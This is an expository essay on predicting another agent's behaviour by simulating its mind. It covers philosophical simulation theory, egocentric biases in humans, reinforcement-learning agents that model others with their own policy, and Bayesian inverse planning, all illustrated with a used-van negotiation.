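# Predicting another agent by emulating its mind, and how far this works when the agent runs on different hardware

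## What it means to emulate another mind

To emulate another mind is to predict what an agent will do by running a process that works roughly as the agent's mind does. People do this informally whenever they ask what they would do in someone else's place. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much of our everyday understanding of other people depends on it. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether it could work between very different kinds of minds.

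A seller wants 10,000 dollars for a used van. The buyer first offered 8,000, then 8,500, asked twice about the gearbox and let slip that a delivery contract starts on Monday. The seller is considering a final price of 9,200 and wants to know beforehand whether the buyer will accept, make a counteroffer or walk away. The seller is the predictor, and the buyer is the counterparty, the agent whose behaviour the predictor wants to foresee.

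### Four routes to a prediction

The most literal way to predict what the buyer will say is to measure the physical state of the buyer's brain and use the laws of physics to calculate which sounds will come out of the buyer's mouth. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the physical stance. It should always work in principle, but nobody can do it for a person. Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) points out that even a computer has too many critical physical variables for any calculator to handle. Eronen and Bringmann argue that even for *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons, the worm's context and behaviour give better predictions than theories that start from its lower-level parts.

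Dennett imagines Martian super-physicists for whom such a calculation is possible. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. Dennett argues that they would still miss something unless they also saw that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Likewise, the buyer of the van can accept by nodding, sending a message or reaching for a chequebook, and the seller cares only that the buyer accepts.

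A theory of minds works at that coarser level of detail. The seller takes some general knowledge, for instance that people concede more as a deadline nears, and applies it to this buyer. Dennett's intentional stance is a very simple theory of this type. The seller treats the buyer as a rational agent, works out what the buyer ought to believe given what they have seen, and works out what they ought to want. The seller then predicts that the buyer will do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs. For example, a buyer with a contract on Monday and no van ought to want a van by Sunday night. Dennett acknowledges that this method won't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though it may well show that the trader won't buy utilities today. In chess, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

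The seller need not be able to write the theory down. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, explains that on the usual account people know it tacitly, as native speakers know the grammar of their language. Talk of tacit knowledge could easily be just a figure of speech, so Heal (1994) adopts a test Davies had proposed, on which someone tacitly knows a theory only if each of its propositions has a separate, causally active element inside that person.

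The seller could also predict what the buyer will do without considering the buyer's mind. A dealer with records of 2,000 past sales can look up how often buyers who had already raised their offer once went on to pay eight per cent more, and base a prediction on that. This is statistical extrapolation, and for an ordinary sale it may be all the seller needs. It struggles with situations that the records do not contain. If the van fails to start in front of the buyer, a seller with no record of such a sale can still predict fairly well how the buyer will react. *The Comedy of Behaviorism* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a related argument against the behaviourists, psychologists who thought it unscientific to speak of minds. It argues that people correctly predict a wide variety of behaviour that Pavlovian conditioning cannot account for.

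In emulation, the seller sets up a process that works as the buyer's mind does, gives it the buyer's situation and observes what it does. Saxe (2005), who disputes the idea that people mostly predict each other this way, illustrates how emulation differs from applying a theory in *Against Simulation*. Someone who wants to know where an inner tube will land at the bottom of a water slide can use equations or send a miniature tube down a scale model of the slide. The scale model requires no theory of momentum, but it must resemble the real slide in the ways that affect where the tube lands. For most people, the most readily available model of another mind is their own. When they use it as the model and give it the other agent's supposed beliefs and goals, the method is self-emulation.

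In practice the routes mix. Dennett's recipe ends with "a little practical reasoning" from beliefs and desires to an action, and the seller presumably does that reasoning with the same faculties they use to make their own decisions.

### Why a similar brain makes a good hypothesis

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that people have to use their own brains as models to begin predicting other brains, even though they don't understand how those models work. People came to understand gravity and cars by observing the whole, observing the parts and building up a theory. Yudkowsky thinks brains are so complex that a human who approached one this way would not come up with a hypothesis worth testing within a lifetime. But everyone already has a brain very similar to the one they want to predict. They can put their own brain into a similar state and use what it does next as the hypothesis.

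Emulating another mind gives a prediction without an explanation. A seller who thinks "that would annoy me" may be right about the buyer without knowing what annoyance consists of or how to write a program that has it.

Yudkowsky (2006) attributes this luck to what evolutionary psychologists call the psychic unity of humankind, the rule that any complex machinery in the human mind must be universal in the species. The reasoning is that a complex organ depends on many genes at once, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes every generation, so if each of those genes were rare, the whole organ would almost never form. People differ in temperament and knowledge, but on this view they all share the same basic mental machinery.

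Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the use of one's own brain "the only possible way". His argument concerns one person starting from scratch, but a theory of minds could be innate. Davies describes a version of the rival view on which people are born with tacit knowledge of psychology, which would have evolved over a great many lifetimes. A useful theory also doesn't have to describe neurons, and Dennett's recipe predicts a good deal of behavior while ignoring them. *Sympathetic Minds* opens with mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches the same act. Burton (2013), in *A Skeptic Considers the Hype over Brain Cells Linked to Complex Behavior*, argues that these fall short of what some researchers have claimed for them. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on mirror neurons, because it rests on the similarity of whole brains.

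A more modest version of the argument, based on efficiency, holds up better. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a system should build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in and avoid the work of acquiring, storing and applying the theory. The argument applies only if the two systems are alike.

Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean only this use of one's own brain to predict another person. People also have sympathy, which makes them smile when the other person smiles and hurt when they hurt. Yudkowsky guesses that sympathy began with relatives and spread to allies, since an animal that winces when its friends wince will take care not to make them angry. In the van sale, a seller who can imagine feeling the buyer's dread of a Monday without a van might take 300 dollars off the price or might hold firm because of it, so skill at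 predicting the buyer is not evidence of goodwill. Yudkowsky also thinks prediction doesn't require empathy, since a machine could model a person directly, without using its own mind as a stand-in.

### From fellow-feeling to prediction

Philosophers applied the idea of emulating another mind to feelings before they applied it to thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) follows other scholars in tracing the idea to the writings of David Hume (1739) and Adam Smith (1759) on sympathy. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith explained why one person's misery troubles another, writing that it happens "by changing places in fancy with the sufferer". Immanuel Kant, whom the reference article *Simulation Theory* quotes, applied much the same idea to thinking when he wrote that to represent a thinking being, I must put myself in its place.

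In the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Dilthey and others applied the idea to the study of history. They held that historians need *Verstehen* (German for "understanding"), a grasp of past actions from the inside. R. G. Collingwood took up the idea in the 1940s, when, according to Davies, philosophers were debating whether the methods that work for material objects also work for the human world. In 1960, W. V. Quine used the idea to explain how we report what someone believes. On his account, we imagine ourselves in the state of mind that the person's remarks suggest, then say what comes naturally to us in that state.

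The current debate dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism" (reprinted in 2003). They worked independently, according to an earlier version of the Stanford entry. Both argued against theory-theory, the view that people understand one another by applying stored, often tacit, knowledge of how minds work. In one form of this view, as Heal's paper describes it, we look at other people as we look at stars, clouds or geological formations, as complex objects whose insides we can only guess at from their outward behaviour. Gordon and Heal introduced an alternative, simulation theory, which holds that people understand others mainly by self-emulation. According to the Stanford entry, this means we don't need stored information about how other people's minds work, because we reproduce their mental processes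 ourselves.

Another early defender, Alvin Goldman, stated in 1989, in a passage that Davies quotes, that such a prediction comes out right if two conditions hold. The predictor's process must be the same as the counterparty's, or relevantly similar to it, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. The predictor then ends up where the counterparty will, without needing a theory of how the process works. The first condition is easy to take for granted between two human beings, but Goldman's wording does not restrict it to them or mention neurons. Whether an agent on different hardware can meet it depends on what "relevantly similar" covers.

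### What "different hardware" can mean

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels: the function it computes, or its task; the algorithm, or the procedure it follows to perform that task; and the physical implementation of that procedure. The Stanford entry also uses these levels. For adding up a bill, the function maps a list of prices to their total. One algorithm is to start from the right-hand column and carry the tens. A shop till and a child with a pencil can both follow this algorithm, though the till uses wires and transistors and the child uses nerve cells. A till that stores numbers in binary computes the same function with a different algorithm.

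So when people remark that a counterparty runs on different hardware, they may have any of three quite separate differences in mind.

Different hardware may mean a different substrate, the physical stuff that a mind runs on. Suppose engineers copy the buyer's brain into a computer, neuron for neuron, and the copy does the bargaining. The implementation has changed from cells to chips, but the algorithm and the function are the same. Functionalism would imply that the copy still wants a van, because it holds that what makes something a desire or a belief is its role in the system and not its internal constitution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism explains. The seller doesn't have to decide whether this is right. If the copy answers every offer as the buyer would have, an emulation that worked on the buyer will work on the copy. Substrate still matters in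 a limited way, for speed and for breakdowns. According to Dennett, only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, and the two buyers malfunction differently, since the original gets tired and the copy loses power.

Or they may mean the architecture, which is how a mind's processing is organised and belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. Suppose the buyer is a purchasing program that lists every van for sale within fifty miles, scores each one and accepts any price below a threshold computed from the scores. It might buy the same vans as a human buyer at the same prices, but it would choose them by different steps. A seller who tries to imagine how tired of haggling it must be is imagining a state the program doesn't have. Two programs on one laptop can have different architectures, and the copied brain keeps its architecture on a new substrate.

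The remaining difference, in learned concepts and goals, is common between people. A buyer with an ordinary brain may be a scrap dealer who breaks vans up for parts, in which case mileage hardly matters and the contract on Monday may be a bluff. In Marr's terms, goals are closest to the function, since they determine what the processing is for, while concepts are part of what the algorithm works on. Concepts and goals are worth separating from architecture because a mind learns them from experience, and a predictor can often discover them by watching or asking.

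The three differences can occur separately, but they tend to occur together. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) presents an earlier scheme with four levels and calls them "nearly independent", but adds that the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, and that the choice of algorithm depends on the mechanisms as well as the problem. A neuron may connect to thousands of others and a logic gate to only a handful, so a procedure that is efficient in a brain may be inefficient on a chip. A mind that developed on chips will probably differ from a human one in architecture too, unless someone copied it from a human brain. If it also learned from different experiences, its concepts and goals may differ as well. Someone who knows only that the buyer is a machine knows very little about which of these differences are present.

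Goldman's requirement of a similar process concerns architecture, and his requirement of similar starting states concerns beliefs, concepts and goals. Neither concerns substrate as such. The question is how much of the method still works given each kind of difference. Can a seller who faces an unfamiliar kind of buyer still start from their own mind and correct for the differences, or do they have to build some other working model of the buyer? How accurate are the resulting predictions?

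## Using one's own mind as the model

Suppose the buyer of the van is an ordinary person, so the seller's own mind is about as good a model as any. To predict by self-emulation how the buyer will respond to a final price of 9,200 dollars, the seller first sets aside their knowledge that the gearbox is sound, their fondness for the van, and their desire to get as much money for it as possible. They replace these with what they suppose is in the buyer's mind: a worry about the gearbox, a contract on Monday, and a limited budget. They then let their own decision-making work on these inputs, but stop before acting on the result. If the result is "I'd take it, but I'd ask for new tyres", the seller attributes that decision to the buyer and prepares to discuss tyres.

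In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank stands outside Central Café, wants a beer and believes that the café sells it. His decision-making uses that desire and belief, and he walks in. Somebody at home can imagine having the same desire and belief and will reach an imagined decision to go in, but won't act on it. Philosophers say that this person's decision-making runs off-line.

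Most of the inputs don't need changing, because the predictor changes only those that differ between the two situations or the two people. In an example from Gordon's 1986 paper, quoted by Davies, Gordon imagines hearing footsteps from the basement and asks, "what shall I do now?" Only the footsteps are pretend. Gordon really believes that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder, and really would find an intruder awful.

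### Introspection, and doing without it

Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon disagree about how the seller's imagined decision becomes a belief about the buyer.

Goldman's account has three stages. Suppose you know Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. You imagine believing both things, and your reasoning produces the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. You then introspect, noticing this state in yourself and classifying it as a belief. Finally, you attribute the belief to Tom. Goldman thinks introspection is close to perception. It takes the neural properties of a mental state as input and gives the state's type as output, with no reasoning in between.

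Gordon thinks people can skip the introspection. The philosopher Gareth Evans had observed that if someone asks whether you believe Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you answer by considering whether it is bigger, not by examining your mind. Gordon proposes that we do the same inside a simulation, a method he calls the ascent routine. To work out whether Tom believes Fido enjoys watching television, you take on Tom's view of the world, ask whether Fido enjoys watching television, and attribute your answer to Tom.

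Gordon also distinguishes imagining yourself in someone's situation from imagining being that person in their situation. A seller who asks "what would I do if I needed a van by Monday?" may get a different answer from one who imagines being a cautious buyer who is proud of never having paid the asking price. Gordon compares the second kind of imagining to an actor taking on a part.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to both Goldman's and Gordon's accounts. If understanding others depends on introspection, as Goldman claims, there should be creatures or patients who can introspect but can't understand other minds, and Carruthers says nobody has found any. Gordon's ascent routine has you find out whether you believe something by asking whether it's true. Carruthers argues that this works for beliefs, but that it's hard to see how a similar question about the world could tell you your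 goals, intentions or fears.

Gordon's later version, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, partly addresses this. In this version, the system that plans our own actions also interprets other people's, and by default it uses the same inputs for both. When we see someone step around a puddle, our own dislike of wet feet is already among those inputs, and we leave it there without noticing it and inferring that they share it. Gordon compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a prediction of the next and stores only the differences. We don't apply every input to other people. For example, we don't expect strangers to feel our toothache. Gordon suggests that infants learn such "export prohibitions" as they come to tell themselves apart from others.

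Consistent with this, we normally say "she stepped aside because there was a puddle" and not "because she believed there was a puddle". We mention beliefs when the facts don't explain what someone did, as when a man looking at his phone walks into a lamppost. How much effort projection saves still depends on how similar the other person is to us. Gordon accepts that we might have to correct so much for people from a very different culture that plain projection would be nearly useless, and suggests that for most of human history people seldom met anyone like that.

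### Resemblance and reuse

Simulation theorists also disagree about what makes one mental process a simulation of another. One proposal is that the two must resemble each other. On this view, if Lisa sees a yellow banana and I picture one, my mental image simulates her experience because the two are alike. But resemblance runs both ways, so her seeing the banana would also simulate my picturing it, which is plainly wrong. Goldman fixed the definition by adding that one function of the simulating state must be to resemble the other state. Mental images plausibly have that function, while ordinary seeing doesn't.

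The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that the repaired definition still let in too much. A super-reasoner, Rosanna, might know so much about vision that she could work out, from theory alone, an image just like Lisa's experience. Her image would resemble the original and be meant to, but she would have reached it by the kind of theorising that simulation theory was supposed to replace. Hurley proposed that a simulation must reuse, for a secondary purpose, the mechanism that produces the original state. I reuse my visual system when I picture the banana, but Rosanna works out her image without using hers.

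Goldman replied with another counterexample, in which I use my visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana. I am reusing the same kind of mechanism that she is using, but nobody would say that I am simulating what she sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore settles on a definition that requires both reuse and resemblance.

The best evidence that people reuse their own mental mechanisms comes from mental imagery. Picturing something engages some of the same brain areas as seeing it, and patients who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. Direct evidence is scarce for imagined beliefs. Simulation theorists argue instead that reusing the machinery that forms beliefs would have required less evolutionary change than developing a second set.

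The definition of simulation matters when the counterparty runs on different hardware. In this literature, a "mechanism" is a type of physical structure, such as a part of the brain. If simulation strictly requires reusing the same type of mechanism, the seller can simulate the human buyer but not the copy on chips, even though the two give the same answers. Jane Heal raised a related difficulty in 1994. Suppose the brain used one mechanism for real decisions and another, working by the same logical principles, for imagined ones. Imagining someone's decision would still seem to be simulating it, so Heal concluded that the definition should not mention mechanisms. Heal's approach is more useful for predicting behaviour, because Goldman's 1989 conditions for a correct prediction require only a relevantly similar process.

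### Theory-theory and the case for mixing

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols drew the same contrast as Saxe, using an aeroplane instead of a water slide. You can predict how a plane will behave in certain weather by calculating from its specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, which is like theory-theory. You can also build a model of the plane and see what the model does, which is like simulation.

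In theory-theory, psychological laws do the work of aerodynamics. A typical one is that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, will decide to perform the action, other things being equal. (Dennett objected to simulation theory that imagining oneself to be something else must draw on a theory of it, an objection that has more force the less alike the two are.)

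Few people now defend either theory as a complete explanation. We seem to know some things by rule. If Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and has just found one, you can conclude that he is happy without imagining being him. But the rule has exceptions, and nobody has a list of them. For example, Jimmy may be less pleased if the dollar turns up in the pocket of the trousers he has just been accused of stealing. We probably spot such exceptions by putting ourselves in his place, so simulation may be at work even when we appear to be applying a rule.

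Heal instead limits simulation to steps that make sense in light of what a person thinks, such as going from "I want sushi" and "Yama Sushi delivers" to picking up the phone. Simulation doesn't cover the effects of a drug, because they don't follow from anything the person believes, so a predictor has to know something about the drug. On Heal's view, the van's seller would simulate the buyer's reasoning about price, and use general knowledge to allow for the cold medicine the buyer mentioned taking at lunch.

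Dividing the work between simulation and theory seems sensible, and the combination works better than either approach alone when the other mind runs on different hardware. A predictor could still simulate the reasoning of a mind that reasons as they do, and learn separately how that reasoning breaks down. By 2017 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described a mixed account as the consensus, but said the evidence did not establish how much each part contributes.

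### When the setting-aside fails

Setting aside one's own beliefs and wants takes effort because they stay active while one imagines someone else's. Gordon points out that we can keep acting while we interpret other people, so the same planning system must be doing both at once. There are signs that this strains the system, since watching somebody else move interferes with people's own movements, especially when the other person is visibly reaching for something. If self-emulation works like this, some of the predictor's own knowledge and preferences should affect the prediction. The predictor would then make egocentric errors, attributing to the counterparty what the predictor itself would think or want in the counterparty's place.

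Young children make the error in an extreme form. In an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), a puppet called Maxi puts some chocolate in a box and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box. Children aged three to four tend to point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is.

Adults do something similar with a tune. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to think of a well-known song and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would identify 50 per cent of the songs, but they identified only 3 of 120, or 2.5 per cent. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* attributes the error to the tappers hearing the song in their heads and crediting their listeners with the same knowledge. The tappers know that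 the listener hasn't been told the song, but they can't hear the taps without the melody.

Economists and psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Colin Camerer and colleagues found that it was weaker when people traded assets in a market than when they only had to predict what others had guessed, so incentives or competition may reduce it. In a subtler experiment, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) told participants about Vicki, who leaves an object in one container and goes away while someone moves it. Participants who knew where it had gone gave a lower probability that Vicki would look in the original container than those who didn't, but only when the story supplied a plausible reason for her to look in the new one. This result is less certain, because the replication catalogue that includes FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* records only one attempt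 to repeat the study, a student project that did not reproduce the finding.

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave Birch and Bloom's task to several language models. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, put almost 100 per cent on the correct container in every condition, showing no bias. Yongsatianchot worries that a model without human biases may be worse at modelling real people. This task is weak evidence for that if people don't reliably show the bias either, and GPT-5 may have seen the task in training, since it was published in 2007. Language models do seem to make the error in longer tasks. *Emergence* (2025) describes planners that give instructions as though everyone shared their information. Its remedy, when a leader sees the whole scene and a follower has only a local view, is to have the follower ask questions, so the leader doesn't have to imagine as much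 of what the follower sees.

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed that adults estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps until the estimate seems plausible. Participants took longer to say that another person would perceive something differently than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. Time pressure made their answers more egocentric, and rewards for accuracy made them less so. Their answers were also more egocentric when they were readier to accept plausible values that came up early in the process. These results are what one would expect if people start from their own view and tend to stop adjusting too soon.

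Brain imaging gives the idea some support. Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell (2010) had people judge near-strangers' preferences and attitudes, such as whether they would fear public speaking or enjoy winter sports. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, increased as the participant's own preference differed more from the one they attributed to the stranger. Dale Barr has argued for a different process, in which our own knowledge biases the estimate from the beginning and we then fail to remove the bias. In a negotiation the two processes would be hard to tell apart, since both leave the prediction too close to the predictor's own view.

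People value a thing more just because they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, show that non-owners fail to appreciate this effect when they deal with owners, and make imperfect choices as a result. They add that people have difficulty learning about the effect, and that misunderstanding it can lead to enmity. In the van sale, a buyer who thinks 8,500 is generous may decide that the seller is greedy, when the seller is merely attached to the van.

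This mistake differs from the tapper's. Van Boven and colleagues say that predicting another person's emotional reaction involves two judgments: how I would react in that situation, and how the other person differs from me. In the van sale, the first judgment can be wrong on its own, because the buyer doesn't foresee how attached they would become to the van if they owned it. The buyer could therefore mispredict even a seller with an identical mind, since the prediction requires putting one's own mind into the seller's state.

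Simulation theory predicts egocentric errors, so its supporters count them as evidence for it, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A person who predicts others with a theory still has to supply it with facts about what the other person knows, and without better information might well start with what they know themselves. The experiments make a good case that people begin from their own point of view, but they don't show whether people then run their own decision-making or apply a rule.

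### Disgust and mirror neurons

A better test is to find people who have lost a feeling and see whether they have also lost the ability to recognise it in others. Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys parts of the brain, comes close to providing one. People with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, although they see normally and still know what disgust is. Luca Barlassina (2013) argues that a theory of disgust can't explain this, because the patients' knowledge is intact. They seem to lack the reaction itself, which the rest of us have in a faint form when we see a disgusted face.

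Bruno Wicker and colleagues (2003) had found a likely basis for that reaction in healthy people. They scanned the brains of participants watching videos of disgusted faces and, later, inhaling foul smells. The left anterior insula responded strongly to both.

The patients could still recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces, so Barlassina proposes a mixed account in which people use simulation to recognise disgust in faces and knowledge to recognise it from other cues. Huntington's disease causes more than one kind of damage, so the two deficits could conceivably have separate causes. Still, Goldman and Chandra Sripada (2005) describe a series of such paired deficits, in which people who lose an emotion also become worse at recognising it in faces. This is some of the best evidence that people use their own minds as models, but it concerns quick, automatic reactions to faces. A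 seller working out how someone will respond to a final price is thinking more slowly and deliberately.

Mirror neurons seemed at first to offer similar evidence for actions. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma came across them while recording from a macaque's brain during an object-retrieval task. Some of the neurons that fired when the monkey grasped objects also fired between trials, when it stood still and watched an experimenter set out the next object. In 1998, Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese suggested that such neurons might be a basis for simulating other minds.

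Neurons that fire while a monkey watches an action may not be what enables it to understand the action. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy revised its entry in 2017, nobody had tested whether disrupting a monkey's mirror neurons impairs its understanding, and studies of people with damage to the corresponding areas were inconclusive. Pierre Jacob has suggested reversing Gallese and Goldman's order, so that the observer first works out what the other agent intends and the mirror neurons then help to predict its next movement. Rizzolatti replies that the critics misread the findings. Goldman prefers to rest the case on emotions, where the evidence is stronger. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025), which builds a computer model inspired by these cells, still described the contribution of mirroring to understanding as underexplored.

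### Machines that use themselves as the model

Reading a software agent's code shows whether it reuses its own decision-making to predict others. An early agent that did so was Max T. Mouse, an animated character from 2005 that interpreted the movements of another mouse, Morris, through its own repertoire of actions. Polceanu and Buche (2014) surveyed such systems in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* and found that they did very well with similar agents in familiar settings. Mapping the features of one agent onto the other got harder as the agents became less alike.

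Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a version that learns. Their agents play small grid games in which each has a goal that the other can't see. Each agent chooses its moves with a neural network. The network takes in the state of the board, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for every possible move. To model the other player, the agent runs the same network with the two goals swapped and the board described from the other side. Once the other player has moved, the agent keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts its guess to make that move more probable. It looks for the goal *z* that maximises log π(*a* | *s*, *z*), where π is the agent's own policy, *a* is the observed move and *s* is the board as the other player sees it.

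In one of the games, two partners collect coins of three colours. Each has one colour as its goal, and both lose reward for collecting the third. For comparison, Raileanu and colleagues trained other agents to predict the partner's next move directly, without inferring a goal. These agents predicted about half the moves correctly, but picked up as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's. The agents that used themselves as the model picked up significantly more of their partner's coins. In a competitive game in which only one player can finish its recipe, they won about 75 to 80 per cent of the time against the alternatives. Across all the games, they correctly inferred the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

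Their advantage was smallest in a game where one player holds a door open and the other walks through it. An agent can use its own policy to model the player at the door only after it has learned to play that role itself. The same presumably holds for people, so a seller who has never had to buy anything in a hurry has less experience to draw on when predicting a hurried buyer. Raileanu and colleagues also assumed throughout that the other player was just like the self, and left players who differ to future work.

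*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) relaxed the assumption a little. In its example, a person who loves chocolate and hates liquorice sees somebody enjoying liquorice, and can make sense of it by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. *EMOTE* keeps the observer's own values and changes the scene, whereas Raileanu and colleagues keep the scene and search for a goal.

Suppose the learning agent collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. A first network repaints the scene, ideally by swapping the colours. A second network, a copy of the learning agent's own action-value function (its estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring), then evaluates the repainted scene. Training adjusts only the first network, and it minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

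(1 − δ) × (mismatch between predicted and observed action) + δ × (change made to the scene)

The second term stops the network from generating an entirely new scene whenever that would fit the behaviour. The system then infers the other agent's rewards from the resulting action values.

In two of the test games, a button determines which agent can harm the other. The first network learned to reverse the button's state, turning a 0 into about 0.8 on average and a 1 into about 0.2. In effect, the learning agent used its own fear of being harmed to model the other's. It also harmed the other agent less often than an agent trained only on its own rewards. An earlier system inferred that the other agent strongly valued pressing a button in one layout and slightly disliked it in another, whereas EMOTE's inferences changed little between layouts. The method requires both agents to share the same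 possible states and actions, and enough of what matters to one must have a counterpart for the other. If the other agent cared about something with no equivalent in the learner's world, the network could not translate it into the learner's terms.

Recent systems for modelling other agents usually train a separate network to summarise the opponent's behaviour, which makes them surrogate models rather than self-emulation. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out that Raileanu's method and its successors assume that the other agent's goal comes from a list fixed in advance, which many environments don't have. Their own system combines four summaries of the opponent's behaviour, which predict the opponent's actions, what it observes, the future state of the game and the predictor's own future rewards.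 The system learns how much weight to give each summary, because the best choice varied from game to game.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, use an agent's own workings as a starting guess about what any agent is like. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and another to reach the lower-left edge. A new system started with the food collector's networks and was penalized for moving far from their weights. It then observed the edge-seeker and a randomly moving decoy, with no labels to distinguish them. Over five runs, it learned to imitate the edge-seeker, and after 35 episodes it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the edge-seeker itself. To do this, it had to learn that the decoy's movements did not fit decision-making like its own. Kuhn and colleagues deliberately chose two agents with similar structures and have not yet tested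 how quickly the method fails as the architectures diverge.

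## Inferring beliefs and goals from actions and statements

Using one's own mind as a model only works with the right inputs. If the seller thinks the buyer is desperate for a van but the buyer is looking for a bargain, even a perfect copy of the buyer's decision-making will give the wrong prediction. The seller can't observe the buyer's beliefs and goals and has to infer them from what the buyer does and says.

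### Working backwards from a choice

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer cares mostly about either speed or a low price, but has no idea which. The seller then hears that last month the buyer paid extra to get a roof rack the same day instead of waiting a week for a cheaper one. This suggests that the buyer cares mostly about speed, but people don't always choose what suits them best, so the seller has to decide how much weight to give one purchase.

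Inverse planning answers this by reasoning from the action back to the goal. The predictor considers each goal that the counterparty might have, works out how probable the observed action would be given that goal, and combines the result with how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine them:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying, the predictor scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

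The predictor still needs a value for P(action | goal). Most models get it from the noisy-choice formula, also known as softmax or Boltzmann rationality:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action, given the goal)

Here β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always takes the best option.

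Suppose the option that serves the buyer's goal has a utility of 2, the other option has a utility of 1, and β is 1. A buyer who wants speed then picks the fast, expensive roof rack with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. A buyer who wants a low price picks it with probability 0.27. If the seller initially thought the two goals equally likely, they should now be 73 per cent confident that the buyer wants speed. A second purchase of the same kind raises this to 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²), or about 88 per cent.

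To predict the buyer's next choice between fast and cheap, the seller averages over the two goals, which gives 0.88 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 0.27, or about 0.68. Even certainty about the goal would only raise this to 0.73, since this buyer sometimes chooses badly. The seller's confidence about the goal depends heavily on the assumed β. With a β of 3, one purchase would have made the seller 95 per cent confident, and with a β of 0 the purchases would carry no information.

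The seller can estimate P(action | goal) by imagining what they would do if they urgently needed a roof rack, or by applying a rule such as "people in a hurry pay extra". Bayes' rule works the same way in both cases, so inverse planning is compatible with both simulation theory and theory-theory. The game-playing agents of Raileanu and colleagues did something close to inverse planning by self-emulation when they looked for the goal that made the other player's move most probable under their own policy.

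### How closely people follow the calculation

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason like this. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked objects. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each object was to be the alien's goal.

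Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien walked around the wall, people thought it less likely to want the object it could have reached sooner through the gap. Inverse planning gives the same answer, because an alien that wanted that object would probably have taken the shortcut.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. In the first experiment, a version in which the alien could change its mind about its goal correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. A rule of thumb that picked whichever object the alien had last moved towards did almost as well, at 0.96. The two differed only on a few paths, where the final steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones weren't. In the second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier moment. Here the model's correlation was 0.95 and the rule of thumb's was 0.91.

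The third experiment is more relevant to prediction. Participants saw the alien take one or more complete routes, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The version with changing goals scored only 0.54 this time, and a version with a single fixed goal scored −0.03. A version that allowed a stop on the way scored 0.96. So inverse planning matched people's judgments well in each experiment, but only after the researchers had built in the right kind of goal, which differed between experiments.

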